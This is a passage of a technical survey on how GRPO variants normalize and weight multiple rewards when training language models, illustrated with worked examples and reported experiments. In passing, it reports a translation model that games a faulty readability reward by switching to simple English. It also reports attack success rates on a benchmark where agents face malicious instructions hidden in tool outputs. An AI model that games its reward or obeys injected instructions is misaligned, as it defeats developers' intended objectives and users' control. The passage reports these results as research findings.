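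In the experiments, CorrGRPO mostly beat GRPO. On programming tasks with seven rewards, its average pass rate across four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher for four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For tool calling, the average gain was 1.8 to 2.7 points on three models. For agents that must finish a task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 13.5% to 6.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On another benchmark, the largest model's combined score for usefulness and security was lower with CorrGRPO (79.6%) than with GRPO (80.3%).

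The main experiments compare CorrGRPO with GRPO and, for programming, with GDPO, which standardizes each component first. They don't include a version that only subtracts the mean. Some of the improvement may therefore come from no longer dividing by a small group spread rather than from accounting for correlations.

### Experiments on removing the division

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the division more directly in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They treat each score as the response's true quality plus noise. If the true qualities in a group are nearly equal, most of the spread in scores is noise, and dividing by that spread turns the noise into full-size advantages.

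They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts, using a learned reward model to score quality. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. With a reward that multiplied quality by diversity, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 55.2% and the number of distinct answers per prompt from 3.35 to 5.49, while the creative-writing win rate fell by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. For mathematics with a pass-or-fail reward, the division made little difference.

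Two later papers also favour not dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are graded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of responses scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 with a group scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The best response's lead is ten times as large in the first group, but after division its advantage is 1.22 in both. In the paper's test, the reward rose faster and peaked higher without the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.06 from removing the division when training a model to state its uncertainty accurately.

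In mathematics, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation seems to depend on how hard the problems are. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on batches of 128 prompts with eight responses each. On easy problems, the responses soon received nearly identical rewards, and removing the division made training more stable and improved accuracy. On hard problems, the rewards stayed more spread out, and training went about equally well with or without the division.

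Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared group and batch denominators after subtracting the group mean. The batch denominator gave better results for the base models of both sizes, which they attribute to smaller and steadier updates. This agrees with the formula for pass-or-fail rewards, because a batch denominator does not amplify the prompts on which nearly all answers agree. The experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, not the balance between several rewards. A batch denominator would keep a 0.01 length term small in an all-correct group as long as other groups in the batch contain both right and wrong answers. If nearly every answer in the batch were correct, the batch's spread would shrink and the length term would grow again.

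### Dropping groups without spread

Some methods discard groups in which all the rewards are equal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them by sampling more prompts. With one pass-or-fail reward, such groups have zero advantages anyway, but they can be common. For the 215,608 mathematics problems, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards. Replacing these groups fills more of the batch with prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

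When the reward has several components, the outcome depends on which score the filter checks. If it checks the total, it keeps an all-correct group whose answers differ even slightly in length, and that group then trains the model on length alone. If it checks only correctness, it drops that group along with its length signal. In the batch of two prompts, a filter on correctness would remove prompt 2, where all the answers are wrong. This would reduce style's contribution share under GRPO from 80% to 60% without changing any declared weight or the advantage formula.

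Rangapur and colleagues saw this when training their document-transcription model. They filtered batches by disagreement on one objective, which raised that objective's share of the gradient and weakened the signal for the others. This effect can grow or shrink during training because the filter depends on how much the current policy's responses disagree.

Rangapur and colleagues also tried choosing the pages before training. They sampled the model eight times on each candidate page and set aside 6,096 pages on which the samples agreed. The model already transcribed 4,713 of these correctly and did uniformly badly on 1,215. On the other 168, the reference transcription was suspect. Training on the remaining pages did better than training on the full set at both steps they measured, but the lead narrowed. The two runs also improved on different aspects of the task. They used the full set for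 the final model.

### When subtracting the mean changes the weights

Subtracting a mean is usually harmless because it affects all responses equally. This breaks down when a component depends on the other responses in the group, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove. Suppose each prompt has two responses, and both receive a bonus for how different they are from each other. The bonus is the same for both, so subtracting the group mean removes it completely. In larger groups, such a pairwise bonus keeps only part of the weight it would have if the update followed the group's average reward. For a group of K responses, the fraction is:

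(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is one third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. For a simple symmetric bonus, a developer can compensate by multiplying the declared weight by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight. No weight can restore the bonus in groups of two.

Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. With two responses per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model gave the majority answer nearly every time. A corrected method, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help GRPO.

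Subtracting a mean can also create an incentive for length when the code assigns a reward to each token. Suppose each token carries a small penalty and the average reward per token in a batch is −0.01. Subtracting this average adds 0.01 to every token's reward. A 100-token response gains 1 point in total and a 300-token response gains 3, so the subtraction adds a length bonus that is not among the declared weights. If the average were positive, subtracting it would favour short responses. The open-source module *reward scaling* avoids this by dividing rewards by a running standard deviation without subtracting the mean.

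Subtracting a mean has a different effect if the code first computes advantages by adding up the rewards from each token to the end of the response, as RLinf describes for REINFORCE++. The mean then acts as a baseline, and its effect averages out over many samples if the loss weights every token equally. But long responses count more in the mean and standard deviation because they contain more tokens. If a response of 100 tokens scores 1 and one of 300 tokens scores 0, with no other rewards, the standard deviation is 0.43 over tokens and 0.5 over responses, so one point of reward has a weight of 2.3 instead of 2.

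## Standardizing each reward separately

When code standardizes each reward before adding them together, the declared weight ratio applies per standard deviation of each reward, so the ratio per point varies from prompt to prompt with their standard deviations. Adding the weighted rewards first and then standardizing the total keeps the declared ratio per point.

### Standardize, weight, add

The two best-known versions are MO-GRPO, from Ichihara and colleagues, and GDPO, from Liu and colleagues. Both start in the same way. For each prompt, the code standardizes the group's scores on every component separately, multiplies the results by the declared weights and adds them:

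Aᵢ = w₁(r₁ᵢ − r̄₁) / σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙᵢ − r̄ₙ) / σₙ

MO-GRPO sets every weight to 1, while GDPO allows other weights. With 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style, the four-response example becomes:

| Response | Standardized correctness | Standardized style | Component-first advantage | Total-first advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1.34 | +0.53 | −0.45 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.45 | +0.89 | +1.34 |
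| 3 | −1 | −0.45 | −0.89 | −1.34 |
| 4 | −1 | +1.34 | −0.53 | +0.45 |

Response 1, the plain correct answer, now ranks above response 4, the stylish wrong one. Under total-first, it ranked below. The weights per standard deviation are 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style, as declared. Dividing each by its reward's standard deviation gives the weights per point, which are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for correctness and 0.2 / 2.236 = 0.089 for style, a ratio of about 17.9 to 1.

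The contribution shares also differ from 80% and 20% under this order, because variance grows with the square of the weight. If the two components were uncorrelated, the shares would be 94% and 6%. In this group, where the wrong answers have better style, they are 106% and −6%.

The weight per point also depends on the prompt. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect multiplies each raw score by wₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is that score's standard deviation within the prompt's group. For the earlier prompt with four wrong answers and style scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3, the style scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so style has a weight of 0.4 per point, 4.5 times its weight in the first group.

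Pass-or-fail rewards vary less in this respect. In groups of four, their sample standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it isn't zero. Continuous scores can cause more trouble. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, responses that passed an accuracy check received length rewards between 0.61 and about 0.76. When all four responses passed, GDPO scaled these small differences up to unit variance, and the researchers suspect that part of its gradient was noise.

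### GDPO's second normalization

GDPO then standardizes the combined advantages over the whole batch, so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards. In the batch of two prompts, the second prompt's correctness scores are all equal and contribute nothing, so its advantages are −0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and +0.2. The standard deviation over all eight responses is 0.537. Dividing by it keeps the ratio between the components the same and gives advantages of 0.99, 1.66, −1.66 and −0.99 for the first prompt and ±0.37 for the second.

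With component-first standardization, style keeps its declared weight of 0.2 on the second prompt relative to the first, whereas total-first GRPO cancels that weight and gives advantages of ±1. The component-first method still removes the size of the style differences, so scores of 0 and 10 would have produced the same advantages as scores of 2 and 3.

This protection depends on computing the second standard deviation over the batch. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives GDPO's formula with a second normalization inside each group. There, the second prompt's advantages return to ±1 and the declared weight cancels again. The weight also cancels in the batch version if correctness is saturated in every group. Declaring only "GDPO" could therefore leave a tie-breaker's real weight unspecified.

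MO-GRPO has no second step. Its advantages have a standard deviation of 1.41 with two uncorrelated rewards and 1.73 with three, so adding a reward makes the updates larger.

### MO-GRPO's experiments

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the methods on a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy repeatedly picks one of 50 options. Each option has a fixed quality, which three rewards measure with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, respectively. The second reward also subtracts a tenth of the first. Across five random seeds, with a group size of eight, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which learned to optimize the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

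All three rewards favour the same options, so this experiment doesn't test a conflict between aims. GRPO does badly because the noisiest reward has the widest spread and outweighs the accurate ones. Standardizing each reward helps here because the rewards with little spread are also the most accurate. If a reward's small spread were mostly noise, standardizing it would amplify that noise.

In the translation experiments, which are closer to practical use, the researchers trained three models with about 3 billion parameters to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was jReadability, which rates how easy a Japanese text is to read. For the Llama model, readability scores varied about three times as widely as BLEURT scores on the test set. A separate language model judged the final translations against those from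 the model before this training.

GRPO raised Llama's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had partly stopped writing in Japanese, and in one example it answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. MO-GRPO scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 on BLEURT, and won 68.8% of the comparisons. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rates for the other two models, 76.8% and 88.8%, compared with 66.0% and 53.0% for GRPO.

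A follow-up on English–Chinese translation shows how much of this came from the readability scorer. GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. The researchers then changed the readability reward to penalize text in the wrong language. The share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the win rates were 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Standardizing each reward separately had limited the damage from the faulty reward, but it made much less difference after the reward was corrected.

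Putting the rewards on a common scale also seems to matter more than computing that scale from each group. In the Japanese task, standardizing with constants measured before training also prevented the collapse, with results only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's.

Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference text. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36, while MO-GRPO produced scores of 5.51 and 0.44. This may be partly because conflicting rewards cancel when they are added. If two standardized rewards have a correlation of −0.8, the combined advantage has a standard deviation of only 0.63. The researchers consider it best to stay near the original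 model when rewards conflict, but a developer willing to accept longer answers to get better ones might disagree.

### GDPO's experiments at equal weights

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on tool calling, where the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and averaged the results over five runs. With GDPO instead of GRPO, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%, while the larger model's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and its share of correctly formatted answers from 81.6% to 82.2%.

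Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller model without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, but 0% of the answers had the correct format, compared with 4.7% before training. They attribute the formatting failure to instability. A likelier explanation is that the division had raised the weight of format in groups where correctness barely varied, and that without it format had a small weight everywhere. The ratio between the components cannot explain the failure, because removing a shared denominator leaves that ratio unchanged within each group.

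The comparison did not include a run that divided correctness by a constant and added the two rewards in the usual way. GDPO may therefore outperform GRPO only because it puts the rewards on a common scale, as the translation runs with fixed constants suggest.

In mathematics, both rewards were 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem and equal weights. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the results were:

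| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | Answers over the limit: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but every trained model was less accurate than before training. In 15 comparisons across five test sets and three models, GDPO always had fewer overlong answers, and its accuracy was higher in 10 and tied in one. When the smallest model was trained, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

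Both rewards have the same range here, but their spreads differ once nearly all responses meet the length limit. Suppose 1 response in 16 is too long and half are correct. The standard deviations are then 0.24 for the length reward and 0.5 for the correctness reward. A point of length reward therefore counts about twice as much as a point of correctness reward under GDPO, while the two count equally under GRPO. This could explain why GDPO produced fewer overlong answers, but not why its models were more accurate.

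Other groups have found both large gains and no gains. When Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to call tools, 93.8% of answers were correctly formatted with GDPO and 64.4% with GRPO on summed rewards. Accuracy on the benchmark's measure was 52.1% with GDPO and 51.3% with GRPO. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods scored almost the same, with averages of 3.20 and 3.26 on one test set and a difference of at most 0.01 on the other two.

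In the tool-calling runs of Olaleye and colleagues, GDPO and GRPO reached the same training reward when the reward had two components. GDPO's reward was 7% higher with three components and 13% higher with four. But with four components, GDPO was no more accurate on new prompts. It scored 0.517 and 0.515 in two runs, compared with 0.521 and 0.517 for GRPO.

### The argument from lost distinctions

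Liu and colleagues justify GDPO by counting how many different advantages each method can produce. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO, using the sample standard deviation, gives advantages of ±0.71 both to a pair with totals of 0 and 1 and to a pair with totals of 0 and 2. GDPO gives ±0.71 to the first pair and ±1.41 to the second, in which the better response passes both tests.

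This difference is real, but it affects the relative weight of prompts, because the two pairs belong to different groups. Dr. GRPO also distinguishes the pairs, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, and it keeps the declared ratio per point.

The argument also applies to responses that have different scores but the same total. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on training image-captioning models, proves that total-first code gives such responses equal advantages. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a correct answer with a style score of 0 and a wrong answer with a style score of 4 both total 0.8. If the weights mean that a correct answer is worth four points of style, the two responses should have equal advantages.

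Code that standardizes each reward before adding them breaks such ties according to each reward's standard deviation in the group. Suppose two pass-or-fail rewards have equal weights, and in a group of four responses, one passes only the first test, two pass only the second, and one fails both. The three successful responses have the same total reward, but the one that passes the first test gets an advantage of 0.73 and the other two get 0.42, even though the weights are equal. The difference arises because only one response earns the first reward, which gives that reward a smaller standard deviation.

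The tie remains in some groups. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and they expect nonzero advantages under GDPO. But the two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and all three advantages are zero, as in GRPO.

Counting distinct advantages therefore does not measure how closely training follows the declared weights. Adding a small random number to every score would make almost all advantages distinct without adding any information. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the share of response pairs in a group with nearly equal advantages, for a model that generates several tokens at once and is rewarded for accuracy and speed. Standardizing each reward before combining them lowered this share, and training was also steadier and reached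 a higher reward. The higher reward is evidence for the method, but the lower share of near-ties is not, because random noise would lower it too.

### Equal influence and invariance to scale

Ichihara and colleagues argue for MO-GRPO on the grounds that it gives all rewards the same influence. Their earlier theorem gave the correlation of each reward with the advantage under total-first, and their Theorem 2 gives it for MO-GRPO with n rewards:

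Corr(rₖ, A) = (1 + Zₖ) / √(n + Y)

Zₖ is the sum of reward k's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of all the Zₖ. If the n rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√n with the advantage. With only two rewards, both have equal influence even if they are correlated, because Z is the same for both.

With three or more rewards, the correlations between each reward and the advantage can differ even after standardization. Suppose two rewards are near copies with a correlation of 0.98, and the third is independent of both. Each copy then has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the third reward has a correlation of 0.45. Standardization removes differences in scale, but the quality that both copies measure is still counted twice.

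The other argument is that multiplying a component by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves MO-GRPO's advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. A reader of the declaration therefore doesn't need to know whether a style scorer uses a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. This is useful for learned reward models, whose units are arbitrary, but it is a drawback when the developer chose the units deliberately, for example for a penalty whose size reflects the harm.

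### When the ranking reverses

*Qwen-Planner-Agent*, a report from Alibaba, argues against standardizing each reward separately, because scaling each component by its own spread changes its weight in the original reward space and can alter how responses rank under the combined reward. In the four-response example, response 4 has a higher total than response 1 (1.2 versus 0.8), but standardizing the components before combining them ranks response 1 higher.

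With these weights, a correct answer outranks every wrong one in any group of fewer than 32 responses, whatever their style. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail score never exceeds 0.5, so being correct adds at least 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 to a response's advantage over a wrong one. If two responses in a group of G are d style points apart, the standard deviation of style is at least d/√(2G), so the style lead adds at most 0.2√(2G). This limit is 0.57 in a group of four and reaches 1.6 in a group of 32. In smaller groups, style therefore only affects the ranking among correct answers and the ranking among wrong ones, although a reader would probably expect weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to allow some trade-off between correctness and style.

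The ranking of two answers can also depend on the others in the group. Suppose correctness and style have equal weights, answer A is correct with a style score of 4, and answer B is wrong with a style score of 8. If the other two answers both score 6 for style and one of them is correct, B ranks above A, with an advantage of 0.41 against A's −0.41. If the other two are both wrong and have style scores of 0 and 10, A ranks above B, with an advantage of 1.34 against B's 0.07. When the rewards are summed before standardizing, the order of A and B depends only on their own totals.

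The objection is therefore algebraically correct, but whether it counts against the method depends on what the weights mean. If 0.8 and 0.2 specify how much one raw point of each reward should count, standardizing each reward first applies the wrong weights and changes them from prompt to prompt. If they specify the relative importance of two qualities whose scorers use arbitrary units, there is no particular reason to treat the total-first ranking as correct, because different units would have changed it.

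### Removing the correlations as well

Standardizing each reward separately does not remove the correlations between rewards. In the runs of Olaleye and colleagues, these correlations accounted for 34% of the variance of the sum with two standardized rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. Whitening in the statistical sense removes the correlations by replacing the rewards with weighted sums of them that are uncorrelated with one another.

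Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, use this approach to train LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. Their method, RDPO, first replaces ordinary standardization with a quantile normalization that limits the effect of outliers. For each component and group, it works as follows:

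1. Sort the scores and compute the gap between each neighbouring pair.
2. Divide each gap by a constant β times the component's interquartile range in the batch, add 1 and take the logarithm. This compresses large gaps.
3. Divide the compressed gaps by their sum, and use them to space the scores between a low and a high quantile.
4. Convert each quantile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.

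If the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 20 and β times the interquartile range is 1, the gaps between neighboring scores shrink from 1, 1 and 18 to 0.69, 0.69 and 2.94. With quantiles running from 0.1 to 0.9, the normalized scores are −1.28, −0.75, −0.37 and +1.28. Ordinary standardization would give −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and +1.73. The outlier's share of the total absolute advantage is 35%, compared with 50% under ordinary standardization.

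The component no longer has a single weight per point in this group. Moving from 1 to 2 adds 0.38, while moving from 2 to 20 adds 1.65, or 0.09 per point. The result also depends on β and the end quantiles, so a declaration would have to give both. The end quantiles must lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the normal values would otherwise be infinite.

RDPO then applies what Bai and colleagues call Mahalanobis whitening. The code keeps a running estimate Σ of the covariances between the normalized components and multiplies each response's vector of scores by Σ^(−1/2). Whitening starts after five training steps. Each task uses only the rewards that apply to it. The code then adds the whitened values with equal weights and standardizes the sum over the batch.

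Each whitened value is a mixture of all the components, so a weight on it is no longer a weight on one reward. For two standardized components with correlation ρ and declared weights a and b, the derivation of Olaleye and colleagues gives the weights that actually reach the components:

v₁ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

v₂ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

For declared weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights per standard deviation before any batch step are:

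| Correlation | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 (four-response example) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 | 1.31 | −0.59 |

In the four-response example, the declared weight ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 2.2 to 1. When the correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²), which is 0.47 for these weights, the component with the smaller declared weight gets a negative real weight, and the algorithm favours worse style among equally correct answers.

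Olaleye and colleagues observed such a reversal. They trained a model on school mathematics with a weight of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for stating the answer in a set format, and gave the format reward only to correct answers. Early in training, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, above the threshold of 0.55. With whitening, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose, whereas under GDPO both rose. The researchers advise against whitening a safety reward unless the code prevents its weight from becoming negative.

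Even the phrase "weights on the decorrelated components" is ambiguous, because many transformations remove correlations. The one above keeps each mixture as close as possible to the reward it replaces. Others produce mixtures that don't correspond to any single reward, or that depend on the order in which the code lists the rewards.

RDPO avoids the reversal in tasks with two rewards because it adds them with equal weight. If the two rewards have the same spread and correlation ρ, whitening gives both a weight of 1/√(1 + ρ), so the balance between them doesn't change. Three of RDPO's four tasks have two rewards each, and there whitening mostly changes how much one task counts relative to another. It multiplies a pair with a correlation of −0.5 by 1.41 and a pair with a correlation of +0.5 by 0.82. The balance between rewards can shift substantially only in the writing task, which has three.

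Bai and colleagues also propose a score for judging such methods, which multiplies a term for balance between rewards by a term for low correlation. The balance term is highest when all standardized rewards have equal weights. A method that applied declared weights of 0.8 and 0.2 exactly would get only 0.74 on this term, so the score measures how close the weights are to equal and is a poor measure of how accurately a method applies unequal ones.

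The benchmark results are promising but uneven. On a smaller model, accuracy in following precise instructions was 78.6% with GDPO, 81.7% with the quantile step alone, 81.3% with whitening alone and 83.6% with both. The model's creative writing score fell from 30.1 before training to 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO. On LongCat-Flash itself, RDPO scored higher than GRPO on creative writing (89.0% vs. 82.5%) and hard general prompts (76.1% vs. 65.8%), with small gains and losses in science and programming. That comparison did not include GDPO, so it does not show how much of the gain came from removing correlations.

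## Choosing the data from which the scale is estimated

Whether code standardizes the total reward or each reward separately, it has to estimate a mean and a standard deviation from some set of scores. Two runs with the same formula and declared weights can therefore have different effective weights if they estimate the scale from different data.

### Four sources of the mean and standard deviation

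The code can estimate the scale from the current group, the current batch, running statistics or frozen statistics. For code that standardizes each component, the table lists what makes a component's weight per point drift during training.

| Source | What changes the weight per point |
|---|---|
| Current group | The prompt, the policy, and chance, because a group contains few responses |
| Current batch | The policy and the mix of prompts |
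| Running statistics | The policy, after a delay |
| Frozen statistics | Nothing, unless the developer measures them again |

A common form of running statistics keeps an average m of the scores and an average q of their squares, and updates both at every step:

m ← d · m + (1 − d) · (batch mean of r)

q ← d · q + (1 − d) · (batch mean of r²)

σ = √(q − m²)

The decay rate d sets how quickly old scores lose their influence. *OneThinker* (2025), which describes a model that reasons about images and videos, sets d to 0.99. After 100 steps at that rate, the scores from before those steps still have 37% of the weight.

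Suppose style has a declared weight of 0.2 and its scores have a standard deviation of 2, so its weight per point is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. As the policy improves, most responses become well written and the standard deviation halves to 1. If the scale is estimated from the current group or batch, the weight per point doubles to 0.2. If the scale is frozen, the weight per point stays at 0.1, but the weight per standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A developer can hold only one of these two weights constant when the spread changes.

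With running statistics, the weight per point also doubles eventually, but slowly. If the spread suddenly halves and the mean stays the same, the running variance after 100 steps is 1 + 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 2.10, which gives a weight of 0.14 per point. If the mean also rises from 4 to 8, the weight falls before it rises. After 69 steps, old and new scores count equally in the running statistics, and the gap between their means raises the running variance to 6.5. Style's weight per point is then 0.08, lower than before the policy improved.

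The spread can change much faster than such an average. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained a model to call tools with equally weighted rewards for correctness and format. The correctness reward levelled off around steps 25 to 30, and its spread relative to its mean fell almost to zero, while the format reward rose mostly later. At step 30, running statistics with a decay rate of 0.99 would still give 74% of the weight to their starting values.

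As with the total reward, batch statistics for a component can include the gaps between prompts' average scores. *GoLongRL* (2026), a paper on training with several long-document tasks, excludes these gaps by averaging the within-prompt variances for each task. If two prompts have average scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 each, this method gives a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the pooled 0.32, so the weight per point is 3.2 times as large. When code standardizes each component over the batch, including the gaps can change the ratio between the components' weights, because some components vary more from prompt to prompt than others.

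### Running scales in control tasks

PPO code for control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, already used running statistics. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., 2022) describes the standard version, which keeps a discounted sum of past rewards, R ← γR + r, with γ slightly below 1. The code divides each reward by the running standard deviation of R, without subtracting a mean, and then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the scaling significantly affected performance, but they found no clear evidence that the clipping helps.

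With this method, the scale depends on γ. If the rewards at successive steps are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of R is 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 7.1 when γ is 0.99 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. The NormalizeReward function in Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement-learning environments, gives the discounted sums a variance of about 1. Gymnasium's documentation page *Reward Wrappers* warns that, despite its name, the function does not give the rewards themselves a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

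If the code scales the total reward, γ affects all components equally. MO-Gymnasium, a related library for problems with several rewards, also lets developers scale only one component, in which case γ changes the ratio between that component and the others.

### Scales fixed before training

OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code fixed the scale of its reward model with a gain g and a bias b:

r′ = g · r + b, with g = 1/σ_ref and b = −μ_ref/σ_ref

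*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and von Werra, 2023) describes how the code sets the gain g and bias b that normalize the reward. The code first sets g to 1 and b to 0, then samples prompts from the dataset, generates responses with the original pretrained model, and scores them. The mean and standard deviation of these scores are μ_ref and σ_ref. If they are 2 and 4, for example, g becomes 0.25 and b becomes −0.5, so a one-point difference in raw score becomes a difference of 0.25. The code does this before and after training the reward model, using the same pretrained model both times.

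The scale also determines the effect of other constants in the code. A response without a period between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed score of −1, which is one standard deviation below the pretrained model's average. Once the policy averages +2, that score is 3 points below average instead of 1.

The code later divides the rewards by their standard deviation in each minibatch, after adding the KL penalty to them. The division therefore scales the reward and the penalty equally and preserves the balance set by g.

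Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, froze the scale of every component in a combined reward for answering medical questions. Before training with GRPO, they sampled many responses from the supervised model and measured the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each component. Their Reference-Frozen Normalization then uses these values throughout:

r̃ₖ = clip( (rₖ − μₖ) / σₖ, −δ, δ )

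The limit δ is, for example, 5. Xu and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, their rewards range from pass-or-fail checks to the raw outputs of reward models, and without a common scale the larger rewards would outweigh the smaller ones. Second, the policy changes quickly early in training, so statistics from its current responses fluctuate, which changes the objective and makes the updates oscillate.

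The second reason is plausible, but their experiments compare ways of weighting the frozen scores and do not test frozen against running statistics. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, constants measured before training did almost as well as group statistics.

Even if the component scales are frozen, GRPO divides the combined reward by its standard deviation within each group. When only one component varies within a group, this division can cancel a small weight on that component.

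A frozen scale also depends heavily on what the reference model could already do. If the model passed a check 1% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.1 and a pass is worth 10 times the declared weight. Clipping with a δ of 5 roughly halves that multiple. If the model passed half the time, a pass is worth twice the declared weight. If it always passed, the standard deviation is zero and this method gives no usable scale.

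### Details that change the ratio between components

The starting values of running statistics can matter for hundreds of steps. Suppose correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and style has a standard deviation of 2, with declared weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If both running variances start at 1 and d is 0.99, the code at first divides both components by about 1. A point of correctness then counts about 4 times as much as a point of style, as it would with raw scores. After 100 steps the ratio is 9.4 to 1, and it eventually reaches 16 to 1. The code could avoid this with a warm-up period that collects statistics without updating the policy.

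The same thing can happen when a run restarts from a checkpoint. The normalizer in Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, can save and load its moving averages. If a developer restores the policy but not the averages, the scale resets to its initial value. If the standard deviation of a correctness component had fallen to 0.1, restarting it at 1 would cut the component's weight per point from 8 to 0.8.

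According to a note in Gymnasium's source code, the scaling will be wrong if the normalizer is new or the policy has changed recently. Some earlier versions of the library also computed the discounted sum incorrectly, according to the same note, so the library version can affect the scale too.

The best decay rate depends on how noisy the estimates are. *MARBLE* (2026), a paper on training image generators with several rewards, tested rates from 0.1 to 0.9 for smoothing its reward coefficients. Low rates made the coefficients fluctuate with the noise in each minibatch, and high rates made them adapt slowly. The paper settled on 0.7, at which data from ten steps earlier has almost no influence. At 0.99, that data would keep 90% of its weight.

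It also matters whether the moving average is updated before or after the weights are calculated. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026), on training robots for several tasks, calculates task weights from the previous moving average, so that the current attempts do not influence their own weights. Including the current batch would change little with a decay rate of 0.99, but with a rate of 0.1 that batch would make up 90% of the estimate.

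Training often runs on several machines, or workers, and each may keep its own statistics. Suppose a component has the same mean on two workers but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. One raw point then counts 10 times the declared weight on the first worker and 2 times on the second, or 6 times on average. With shared statistics, it would count 2.8 times on both. Separate statistics for each task similarly make a raw point's weight differ between tasks, but developers may want this. *OneThinker* uses them so that tasks with large rewards do not dominate the others.

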